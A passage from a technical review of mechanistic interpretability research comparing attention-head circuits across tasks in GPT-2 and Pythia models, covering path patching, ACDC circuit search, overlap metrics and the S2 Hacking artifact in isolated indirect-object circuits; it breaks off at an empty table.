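The second task, Colored Objects, is a simplified version of one in BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks "What color is the pencil?" The prompt begins with a solved example about other objects, which is enough to make the model answer with a color. On 1,000 of these prompts, the model always named one of the three colors in the question, but it was right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among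 the three.

The corrupted prompt asks about a different object in the Colored Objects task and, in the paper's example, repeats a different name in the indirect object task. Both changes alter only the repeated item, so the two sets of scores are more comparable than they would be if the two tasks' prompts were corrupted in different ways. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this kind of change traces the value and position of the indirect object. As with the swapped names in GPT-2 Small, the comparison probably misses heads that respond only to the repetition itself.

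Merullo and colleagues knew the second task from earlier work and chose it because it seemed to require the same strategy as the first, selecting one item from a list of candidates. Because they did not pick the task at random, the comparison can show that two different-looking tasks share heads, but not how often this happens.

### The circuits compared by role

The table uses "John" for the repeated name and "pencil" for the object in the question.

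| Step | Indirect object | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads link the second "John" to the first | Duplicate token and induction heads, such as 6.4 and 9.3, link the second "pencil" to the first |
| Direct the copying heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from "John" | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 steer them toward the pencil's color |
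| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | The same mover heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Almost no effect |

Merullo and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, the smallest share that included every head they had assigned a role. This gave 32 heads across the two circuits, of which both circuits contain 25, or 78%. Only the indirect object circuit contains the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only the Colored Objects circuit contains the three content gatherers. Two random sets of heads from this model, of the same sizes as the circuits (29 and 28), would share about two heads.

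But the count gives every head the same weight. Head 19.1 is the most important head for the indirect object task but contributes only about 1% of the logit difference on Colored Objects. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, it attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong name. Among the movers, 15.14 contributes 28% of the logit difference on Colored Objects and 16.15 another 13%, while 18.5 matters much more on the indirect object task.

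Besides their rank, the movers' behavior is evidence that they play the same role in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues plotted how much attention a head paid to a word against how strongly its output favored that word. On both tasks, the more a head attended to a name or color, the more its output favored that word, so the heads copy what they attend to.

The evidence for the content gatherers is also good. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention from the last position to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Blocking attention to the object's name alone was enough to cause the drop. Later components could respond in this experiment but did not restore the answer, so the model apparently has no effective substitute for these heads.

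The duplicate token and induction heads are harder to classify. Many of them pass the standard tests for these types on random repeated text, so their attention patterns are general. But on the indirect object task, the repetition marks the word to avoid, while on Colored Objects it marks the object whose color the model should give. The heads therefore do the same job on both tasks if that job is only to signal where a word occurred before, but not if it includes the effect on the answer.

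### Is 78% a lot?

Merullo and colleagues analyzed two more tasks for comparison. In Greater Than, the year-completion task, MLP layers do most of the computation. In World Capitals, the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". Later heads seem to copy the fact to the end of the prompt in factual recall tasks like this one, so the team expected its circuit to include the mover heads. Four of the circuit's seven heads were movers from both main circuits.

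The published overlap figures for the comparison tasks are 17% to 25%, but they are not directly comparable with the 78%. The 78% is a share of all heads in either circuit. The comparison figures are shares of the new circuit alone, and about half of each new circuit consists of MLP layers, which the two main circuits leave out. The last two columns below show the overlap recalculated from the published head counts.

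| Pair of tasks | Published | Heads in either circuit | Heads in the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object and Colored Objects | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Greater Than and indirect object | 3 of 18 (17%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Greater Than and Colored Objects | 4 of 18 (22%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| World Capitals and indirect object | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 32 (13%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
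| World Capitals and Colored Objects | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The main pair has the highest overlap by every measure, but the size of its lead depends on the denominator. Choosing which heads to list also took some judgment. Head 14.14 is listed as shared between Greater Than and Colored Objects but not between Greater Than and the indirect object task, although another appendix lists it among the leading movers on the indirect object task. Heads 15.14 and 17.4 also contribute to World Capitals, but not enough to be listed.

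On the other two tasks, the mover head promotes the same word it attends to, but on World Capitals it attends to "France" and promotes "Paris". The head is doing the same job on all three tasks if that job is to move whatever earlier layers have stored at a position, but not if it is to copy the attended word.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, make a different objection to the 78%. Two tasks may share a component because they use the same algorithm, or because every task needs that component. To separate these cases, Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and ablated each circuit on every task. With their main method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. On average, the circuits of two different tasks shared 56% of the components found in either one.

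That 56% is not a suitable baseline for the 78%, because most of it comes from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. But researchers could run the ablation test on GPT-2 Medium. If removing the 25 shared heads also ruined unrelated tasks, such as Greater Than, the overlap would be weak evidence of a common method for selecting items from a list.

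A high overlap doesn't guarantee that one circuit can do the other's task, either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the circuits for two tasks, Capital-Country and Hypernymy, have an overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. For another pair with an overlap of 0.64, faithfulness was high in both directions.

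The Colored Objects circuit is probably a more extreme case. Of its 28 heads, 25 (89%) are also in the indirect object circuit, but the content gatherers are not. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduces the model to guessing, so the indirect object circuit alone would almost certainly fail on Colored Objects.

### What path patching avoids

Path patching between two heads takes four runs. In the first two, the researcher records all activations on the clean and the corrupted prompt. The third run uses the clean prompt but replaces the sending head's output with its corrupted output. The researcher holds every later head except the receiving head at its clean output, and records the receiving head's new output. In the fourth run, the researcher inserts this new output into the model on the clean prompt and measures the logit difference. If the target is the logits instead of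 a second head, the third run already gives the logit difference.

When the target is the logits, no other attention head can respond, so none can make up for the loss. In a made-up example, a head adds 2 to the logit difference. If it is missing, later heads add 1, and later MLP layers and the final rescaling add another 0.5.

| Experiment | What may respond | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict direct effect | Nothing | −2 |
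| Path patching to the logits | MLP layers and rescaling | −1.5 |
| Ordinary noising | Everything later | −0.5 |

Path patching therefore avoids the problem that put name mover 9.6 near the bottom of the noising ranking in GPT-2 Small. Erasure by MLP layers and rescaling still affect the results, because Merullo and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, let the MLP layers and the rescaling recompute. If MLP layers compensate more on one task, the same head will still score lower on that task.

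The protection is also weaker for the earlier stages of a circuit, because when the target is another head, the components after it recompute in the fourth run. For example, if an inhibition head misdirects the movers, later heads may offset part of the resulting error before it reaches the logits, which would make the inhibition head's measured effect too small.

Freezing other heads does not help with OR gates. If either of two inhibition heads can steer a mover on its own, both will still appear unimportant. This matters less at the logits, because contributions there roughly add up.

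Patching an intact model also doesn't detect fully dormant backups. Knocking out the movers together revealed the eight backups in GPT-2 Small, but Merullo and colleagues report no such knockout in GPT-2 Medium, although their list of movers may include heads that would count as weak backups. Eight more backups per task would make the overlap 33 of 40 (83%) if the tasks shared all eight, and 25 of 48 (52%) if they shared none.

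### Repairing the Colored Objects circuit

The inhibition heads are active on the Colored Objects task, although they are not part of its circuit. They attend to the answer of the solved example and to all three colors in the question, without favoring the two wrong ones. Replacing their output with its value from the corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 1% to 3%, so they slightly lower it in the intact model. Head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often indicates that a head is inactive.

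Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads work as they do on the indirect object task, directing their attention to the right tokens should help the model with the colored objects task. At the last position, they forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to each split their attention equally between the two wrong colors.

| Heads with forced attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
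| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The combined intervention caused no new mistakes. But accuracy alone is weak evidence for a shared circuit, because the experimenter has to know which colors are wrong and supplies this information to the model. Head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so forcing it to attend to the wrong colors would raise accuracy even if it had no connection to the other heads.

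The mover heads' response is more informative. On the indirect object task, the inhibition heads make the movers attend less to the words they target. Here too, the movers' attention to the wrong colors fell, by 8.7% on average. Their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Merullo and colleagues measured the movers' attention and contribution on the 496 prompts that the model had already answered correctly, so a change from wrong to right answers cannot account for these shifts. Heads that had mattered more in the original path patching also tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

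The movers listed above are all in the same layer as head 19.1 or earlier ones, so 19.1 can't have caused their changes, and the inhibition heads must be responsible. One missing control is to force other heads in layers 12 and 13 to attend to the wrong colors. If the movers changed in the same way, the effect would not be specific to inhibition heads.

The repaired model also contains a small case of redundancy. Forcing only the negative mover raises accuracy by 28.5 points, and forcing only the inhibition heads raises it by 31.9. Forcing both raises it by 44.1 points, less than the sum of 60.4. If every prompt that one change fixes stays fixed when both are in place, then either change alone is enough on at least 16.3% of all prompts. Undoing one change at a time in the repaired model would lower accuracy by only 12.2 points for the negative mover and 15.6 for the inhibition heads, about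 half of what each change adds by itself.

The experiment shows that the connection from the inhibition heads to the movers still works on a very different kind of prompt. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a subcircuit for inhibition and copying that it is able to use across tasks. They are right to claim only an ability, because the intact model does not use inhibition to solve Colored Objects. The count of 25 shared heads therefore correctly excludes the inhibition heads. The team speculates that the content gatherers finish too late in the network to guide the inhibition heads. This is plausible because both groups lie in layers 11 to 13, but the team did not test it.

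GPT-2 Small provides better evidence that a model uses inhibition on a second task. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) gave it a list of objects, then the same objects reordered with one left out, and the model had to name the missing one. Without any intervention, the inhibition heads attended strongly to the objects that occurred twice. This task resembles indirect object identification more closely than Colored Objects does, because here too the repeated items are wrong answers. The model may use these heads when repetition marks wrong answers, and not whenever it has to choose from a list.

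### Fewer shared heads in larger models

Merullo and colleagues also ran the first stage of path patching, from each head to the logits, on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. They compared the ten most important heads for each task, then checked what the top indirect object heads do on Colored Objects.

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 720 | 1,200 |
| Shared among the top ten | 5 | 0 |
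| Roles that recur on both tasks | 5 movers | 4 movers, 1 negative mover |

In GPT-2 XL, heads 35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4 act as movers on both tasks, and 39.9 acts as a negative mover on both. None of these heads ranks among the top ten on Colored Objects, so a head-by-head comparison using that cutoff would suggest that the tasks have nothing in common at this stage. If the intact model relies on these heads at all on Colored Objects, the cutoff causes the comparison to miss reuse.

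Merullo and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater number of paths through a larger model, which makes two tasks less likely to depend on exactly the same heads. The cutoff probably contributes as well. They used the top 2% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, which would be about 14 heads in GPT-2 Large and 24 in GPT-2 XL, but they took only ten from each of the larger models. This stricter cutoff may have excluded heads that would count as shared at 2%. The result also covers only heads that act directly on the logits, so the heads that detect repetition might overlap as much as before.

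### One role or two mechanisms

In GPT-2 XL, the roles match across the two tasks but the leading heads differ. This could be because the model has one large group of mover heads and uses different members for each task, or because it has two separate mechanisms that both happen to copy words, one for names in a story and one for colors in a question. If there is a single group, a discovery about what determines which word the movers copy on one task should carry over to the other, but it might not if there are two mechanisms.

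The five heads that keep their roles are only moderate evidence that a single group of heads serves both tasks. "Mover" is a broad label, and in GPT-2 Medium many heads in the last third of the network do some copying. Judging the result would require knowing how many other late heads in GPT-2 XL also qualify as movers on both tasks. The reported check also tests only the leading indirect object heads on Colored Objects, not the reverse.

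Comparing the heads' outputs would be a stricter test than comparing labels. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison for what it calls lexical task heads. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same outputs. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed.

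A joint knockout could help decide between the two readings. Eight of the ten leading Colored Objects heads in GPT-2 XL are in layers 21 to 33, and the four movers that keep their role are in layers 35 to 39. If all these heads belong to one group, the four movers might contribute little to Colored Objects because the earlier heads have already copied the answer. Knocking out the eight earlier heads should then make the four movers contribute more. Knocking out the leading indirect object heads instead would be much less useful, because nine of the ten are in layers 35 to 42, and most of the Colored Objects heads come too early to respond to their loss.

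Even a positive result would only show that the later heads can take over. It would be more convincing to find that the same signal controls both sets of movers in the intact model. Merullo and colleagues developed a method for this in their 2024 study. It starts from a composition score, which measures how well the directions that one head writes to match those that a later head reads from:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

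The matrix W₁ determines what the earlier head writes, the matrix W₂ determines where the later head attends, and ‖ ‖ denotes the size of a matrix. For whole heads, this score was too noisy to identify known connections in GPT-2 Small. They therefore split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each writing along a single direction. One part of inhibition head 8.6 then scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to name mover 9.9.

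Moving the output of head 8.10 along one of these directions made the mover avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the size and sign of the shift. Random heads had no such effect. In GPT-2 XL, a researcher could find the corresponding directions on indirect object prompts, then apply them on Colored Objects prompts. If both sets of movers changed their targets, they would share a control signal, and treating them as one role would be justified. If only the indirect object movers responded, two mechanisms would be more likely.

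Another approach is to select heads on one task and test the same heads on another. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, point out that this tests a different claim from selecting heads again for each task. They chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated letters, then ablated them on a task that asked which of two statements had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different tasks returned different heads, but interventions found on one task still transferred to others.

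A researcher could run the same test on the leading indirect object heads in GPT-2 XL, using Colored Objects prompts. The researcher would also need prompts that combine features of the two tasks, such as a Colored Objects question with names in place of colors. These are needed because some movers respond more strongly to particular words. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, mover 19.15 reacts too strongly to "brown" and causes many errors. If different heads led as soon as names replaced colors, the leading heads for the two tasks might differ only in the words they handle best. If different heads led only when the form of the question changed, separate mechanisms for the two tasks would be the better explanation.

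## One task that yields many different circuits

A circuit search can return different circuits even when the task stays the same, so different leading heads on two tasks don't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept one task, varied only how common the words in the prompts were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, circuits found on words of different frequency shared only 37% of their connections, yet they did almost as well on each other's prompts as on their own.

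### A task that only requires copying

Each prompt consists of unrelated words: a five-word prefix, a target word, ten filler words, and the same prefix again. The model should then output the target. This is the standard task for induction heads working with previous token heads. The corrupted prompt replaces the second prefix with random words, so nothing in it identifies which word is the target.

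Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in The Pile, the models' training data, and formed four frequency bands of 703 words each. All words were lower case, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths so that rare words would not also be longer. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands and used common words more often. For each condition, they generated three separate sets of prompts and extracted one circuit from each, for a total of 15 circuits per model.

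The four larger models gave the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M was right only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are less reliable.

### How the search prunes connections

The search method was ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It looks for edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each component it noises the incoming edges one at a time and removes an edge for good if

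D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and τ is a cutoff the researcher chooses. Bayat Makou and colleagues print the rule without the subtraction. They almost certainly used the version above, because their finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, hundreds of times their cutoffs.

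ACDC is a greedy search, so it keeps only one edge of the OR structures that Chen and colleagues describe. The order of testing can decide which, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it changed their results. But a fixed order does not guarantee the same choice every time. Suppose ACDC always tests edge A before edge B, with a cutoff of 0.00063, the value used for Pythia-1.4B:

| | Rare words | Common words |
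|---|---|---|
| Rise in D without A | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| Decision on A | Remove | Keep |
| Rise in D when B is removed next | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| Decision on B | Keep | Remove |

A difference of 0.0001 in the first measurement leads to circuits with opposite edges. Neither choice of edge means the model relies more on one edge for rare words and on the other for common ones.

Some evidence suggests that edges found in only one condition are marginal in this way. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by a separate, gradient-based estimate of importance. The edges found in every condition ranked well within the top N, where N is the number of edges ACDC kept. Depending on the model, 59% to 84% of the edges found in only one condition ranked below the top N.

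A better search might still find many circuits for the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and on average each allowed about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The circuit count is high partly because circuits that differ only by a surplus connection are counted separately. The number of interpretations rose steeply with the size of the network, but it fell when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to four. Language models are larger but also compute more functions, so it is hard to predict from these results how many alternatives they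 contain. Méloux and colleagues also warn that toy networks may not be representative.

### How much the circuits differ

The table gives the overlap between circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. It also gives the circuits' accuracy on prompts from their own condition and from the other four.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
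|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

An overlap of 0.37 is far above chance. The circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain about 3% of the model's edges, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.01.

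Most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency. Two circuits from the same frequency band differ nearly as much as two from different bands, although the small gap is statistically reliable in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its extractions. Each extraction used new prompts, so this variation comes from the sample of words as well as from any instability in the search. The variation hardly affected performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on prompts from another extraction in the same band, the average accuracy in each model was between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original.

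Repeating the search on the same kind of words gives circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, so an overlap of 0.37 between a circuit for rare words and one for common words is little evidence of two mechanisms. A researcher who extracted only one circuit for each kind of word would miss this, because they would have no repeated searches to compare against.

Frequency did affect circuit size in the four larger models, where circuits found on rare words had more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, they had 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rare ones. This difference could arise without specialization, because larger circuits should do better everywhere and rare words may be harder for any circuit.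 The accuracy columns in the table balance out both influences, because the two averages weight every circuit and every set of test prompts equally. They still show an advantage of two or three percentage points for circuits tested on their own condition.

### Adding edges to a shared core

Bayat Makou and colleagues then looked at the edges that all five conditions share. This strict core reached 67% of the complete circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160M, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. We would expect a low figure if many edges have substitutes. When some circuits contain edge A and others contain its substitute B, the strict core contains neither, so the route is broken.

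Relaxing the rule to keep edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the complete circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The copying heads also belong mostly to the shared part. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the target have edges in the strict core. The larger core still varies somewhat across bands. In Pythia-1.4B, its versions for different bands overlap by 0.66, which is much more than the complete circuits do but well short of 1.

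Another test takes edges labeled as specific to one band, adds them to the strict core, and compares the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In Pythia-1.4B the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so the efficiency was 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

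This result may be weak evidence about edges unique to one band. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own condition equals, to two decimals, the gap between the strict core and the complete circuit. We would expect this if the test had added back every edge outside the core, in which case it repeats the comparison of complete circuits in the table above. Otherwise, edges that rarely recur from one extraction to the next would have to close the whole gap by themselves in every model.

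A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 also remained on the edges' own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared with zero ablation. But with zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point in the three largest models, so there was hardly any effect left to compare.

### Counting edges or counting components

The tests above are edge-level, meaning they keep only the edges on the circuit's list and corrupt all the others. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most earlier studies used a more lenient test, which they call source-level. It keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if even one of them is on the list.

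For example, suppose head P can pass a signal to the output through head A or head B. The list contains only P → A and B → output, so neither route is complete.

| Edge | On the list? | Edge-level test | Source-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → A | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| A → output | No | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| P → B | No | Corrupted | Kept |
| B → output | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| Signal reaches the output? | | No | Yes |

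In the edge-level test, A receives the signal but can't pass it on, and B can reach the output but doesn't receive the signal. The source-level test also keeps P → B, because P has another edge on the list. This completes the route through B, so the list appears to explain the behavior even though it omits a necessary edge.

The strict core of Pythia-1.4B is an extreme case. Its accuracy rises from about 12% in the edge-level test to about 97% in the source-level test, an increase of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points for the strict core of Pythia-70M. The strict core has many broken routes, so complete circuits would presumably gain less.

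The study's main warning is that researchers may see different mechanisms where there is only one, but source-level testing can lead to the opposite error. Suppose a researcher lists the edges that two tasks share, runs a source-level test on each task, and gets high accuracy on both. This doesn't establish that the tasks share a working mechanism, because the test may have succeeded on each task by restoring different edges that were not on the list. Merullo and colleagues found a 78% overlap between two tasks, but they counted heads, so we can't tell from this figure whether the shared heads are connected in the same way on both.

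### Swapping internal states between bands

An interchange intervention copies the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into the run on another prompt. It succeeds if the model then outputs the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, it succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

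Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the bands' internal representations are causally interchangeable. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which is the last layer in Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and close to the last in the other two. By then the model has largely computed its answer, so the swap mostly transfers that answer. In layers 0 to 2, swapping never transferred the target. The experiment shows that the model represents a finished answer in much the same form whether the word is rare or common, but it can't show that the same heads computed the answer.

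### A second task and a control with two rules

The team repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase like "The keys on the cabinet". Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three frequency bands they could match for word length. Edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But the effects of frequency did not replicate. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer was reversed in four of the five models. In Pythia-410M, circuits from different bands overlapped more than circuits from the same band. The second task therefore supports the finding that one task can yield many circuits, but provides little evidence that word frequency causes the differences.

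High transfer would mean little if these methods could not detect two mechanisms when they exist. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt showed which one applied. One rule was to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

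Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers disrupted copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs there did the reverse. The team then ran the full procedure on these six:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The test scored each answer against the other rule's answer, so guessing between the two would score 50%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06.

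The control shows that the procedure can distinguish two rules that use different kinds of component. The case that matters most for component reuse is harder to distinguish, because the model follows the same rule throughout but uses one group of heads on rare words and another on common words. If each group could also do the other's work, the circuits would transfer well between rare and common words, and the procedure would report a single mechanism.

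### Which route the intact model takes

The same difficulty affects the study's main inference, because success in a circuit test shows only that the circuit's edges are sufficient. Suppose again that a signal can travel through component A or B. In one model, both carry it on every prompt. In another, A carries it on rare words and B on common words, but each takes over when the other fails. Circuits through A and through B would work on both kinds of word in both models, even though only the first model uses the same components throughout.

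Bayat Makou and colleagues partly concede this. Their results directly support the claims that the search is unstable and that several sufficient circuits exist, but they say the results do not establish that the model really contains several independent pathways. Their title goes further by claiming "one mechanism". The study gives good reason not to infer two mechanisms from two lists of edges, but it does not show that the intact model handles rare and common words in the same way.

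One of their results suggests that the pathways are not fully independent. Removing a circuit's edges from the otherwise intact model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. A complete second route outside the circuit should have preserved some accuracy, so the substitutes probably replace single links in a mechanism whose other parts are indispensable.

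A result from the intact models also suggests that the bands differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer to see when the prediction settled on the final answer. This happened 61% to 72% of the way through the network for common words and 78% to 90% for rare words. They interpret this as a difference in timing within one circuit. It could also mean that rare words depend more on later components, and the team found slightly larger contributions from late MLP layers on those words. Measuring each head's direct contribution in the intact model, separately for rare and common words, would distinguish between these explanations better than more transfer tests would.

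### An algorithm that outlasts its heads

Heads can also change roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this role late in training just as head 11.0 took it up. Yet the importance of each main step in the indirect object circuit stayed roughly constant. For example, the heads that act directly on the answer always accounted for more than 70% of the effect at that step.

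Comparing head numbers would miss this continuity, as it would in the larger GPT-2 models, where roles recurred but the leading heads differed. But Tigges and colleagues selected the heads for each role again at every checkpoint, so their measure shows that the same kinds of head remained important, not that the heads in each class worked in exactly the same way. They suggest that self-repair may have kept performance stable, but they did not test this. Training could also have changed the weights so that a new head took over gradually, which would not require the model to have a substitute ready at any one time.

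## A circuit that works on prompts where its algorithm should fail

Bayat Makou and colleagues moved circuits between rare and common words, but the copying task stayed the same. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, with prompts where its supposed algorithm should no longer find the answer. The isolated circuit still preferred the right name almost every time, and by a wider margin than the full model did. They traced this success to the way they had isolated the circuit, so it is not evidence of how the full model handles these prompts. Separate experiments on the full model suggested that it does reuse the circuit's heads.

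### Prompts that repeat both names

The algorithm discards any name that occurs twice, so Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which it should fail by repeating the right answer too. Their first variant, DoubleIO, inserts "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence about John and Mary. The second, TripleIO, also adds "Mary sat on a bench". The right answer is still "Mary", but both names occur more than once, so the algorithm would discard both.

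Wang and colleagues had already used similar prompts to mislead the full model. Adding a sentence that repeated the right name cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The drop therefore came from repeating the right name rather than from lengthening the prompt, as one would expect if the model relies on detecting repetition.

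Wang and colleagues did not test the isolated circuit on these prompts. Nainani and colleagues did, with 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, isolated circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model still preferred "Mary" on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. But a circuit that explains the model should perform worse where the model does, and this circuit scores as high on TripleIO as on the original prompts.

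### How isolating the circuit gives away the answer

Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 Hacking, after S2, the label for the second occurrence of the subject (here, the second "John"). It depends on a detail of how Wang and colleagues defined the circuit, which lists the positions at which each head matters as well as the heads. On the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the duplicate token and induction heads are on the list only at the second "John". On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following consequences:

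1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads can detect a repetition at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. To isolate the circuit, the researcher replaces everything off the list with its average. This includes what these heads do at the second "Mary".
3. The only repetition the remaining heads can now report is that of "John".
4. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name.
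5. The name movers copy "Mary".

The second "John" marks the wrong answer in every prompt, so by keeping only that position, the researcher gives the circuit information about which name is wrong. The same problem arose on Colored Objects, when Merullo and colleagues forced heads to attend to the wrong colors.

Attention patterns support this explanation. For each head, Nainani and colleagues divided attention to the position that helps the right answer by attention to the position that helps the wrong answer. For inhibition head 8.6, this ratio is about 1 in the full model and more than 2 in the isolated circuit. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also attend roughly equally to both positions in the full model, but clearly more to the helpful position in the isolated circuit.

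They conclude that S2 Hacking is a by-product of the knockout procedure, not how the full model solves the task. This is right for the complete sequence, because the full model receives the signal from the second "Mary". But parts of the sequence also occur in the full model, where inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 already attend more to the second "John", which may be why the model usually gets the answer right. The knockout exaggerates this preference by removing the competing signal.

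Source-level testing makes a circuit look better because it keeps connections that are not on the list. Here a stricter test also makes the circuit look better, because it removes a connection that would have pushed the circuit toward the wrong answer. Strict testing therefore does not always prevent an inflated score.

### What the full model reuses

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out how the full model handles them. The same name movers had large direct effects on the logits, and no other head had a large enough effect to count as a new name mover. The same inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers. Patching from the second "John" identified the same duplicate token, induction and previous token heads further upstream. Patching from the second "Mary" also identified these heads, but with the opposite effect, because a signal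 that "Mary" is repeated leads the inhibition heads to suppress the right answer.

They then restored the missing input from the second "Mary" by adding 10 edges to the circuit's original 110. For TripleIO, they added another 10 edges from the third "Mary".

| | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|
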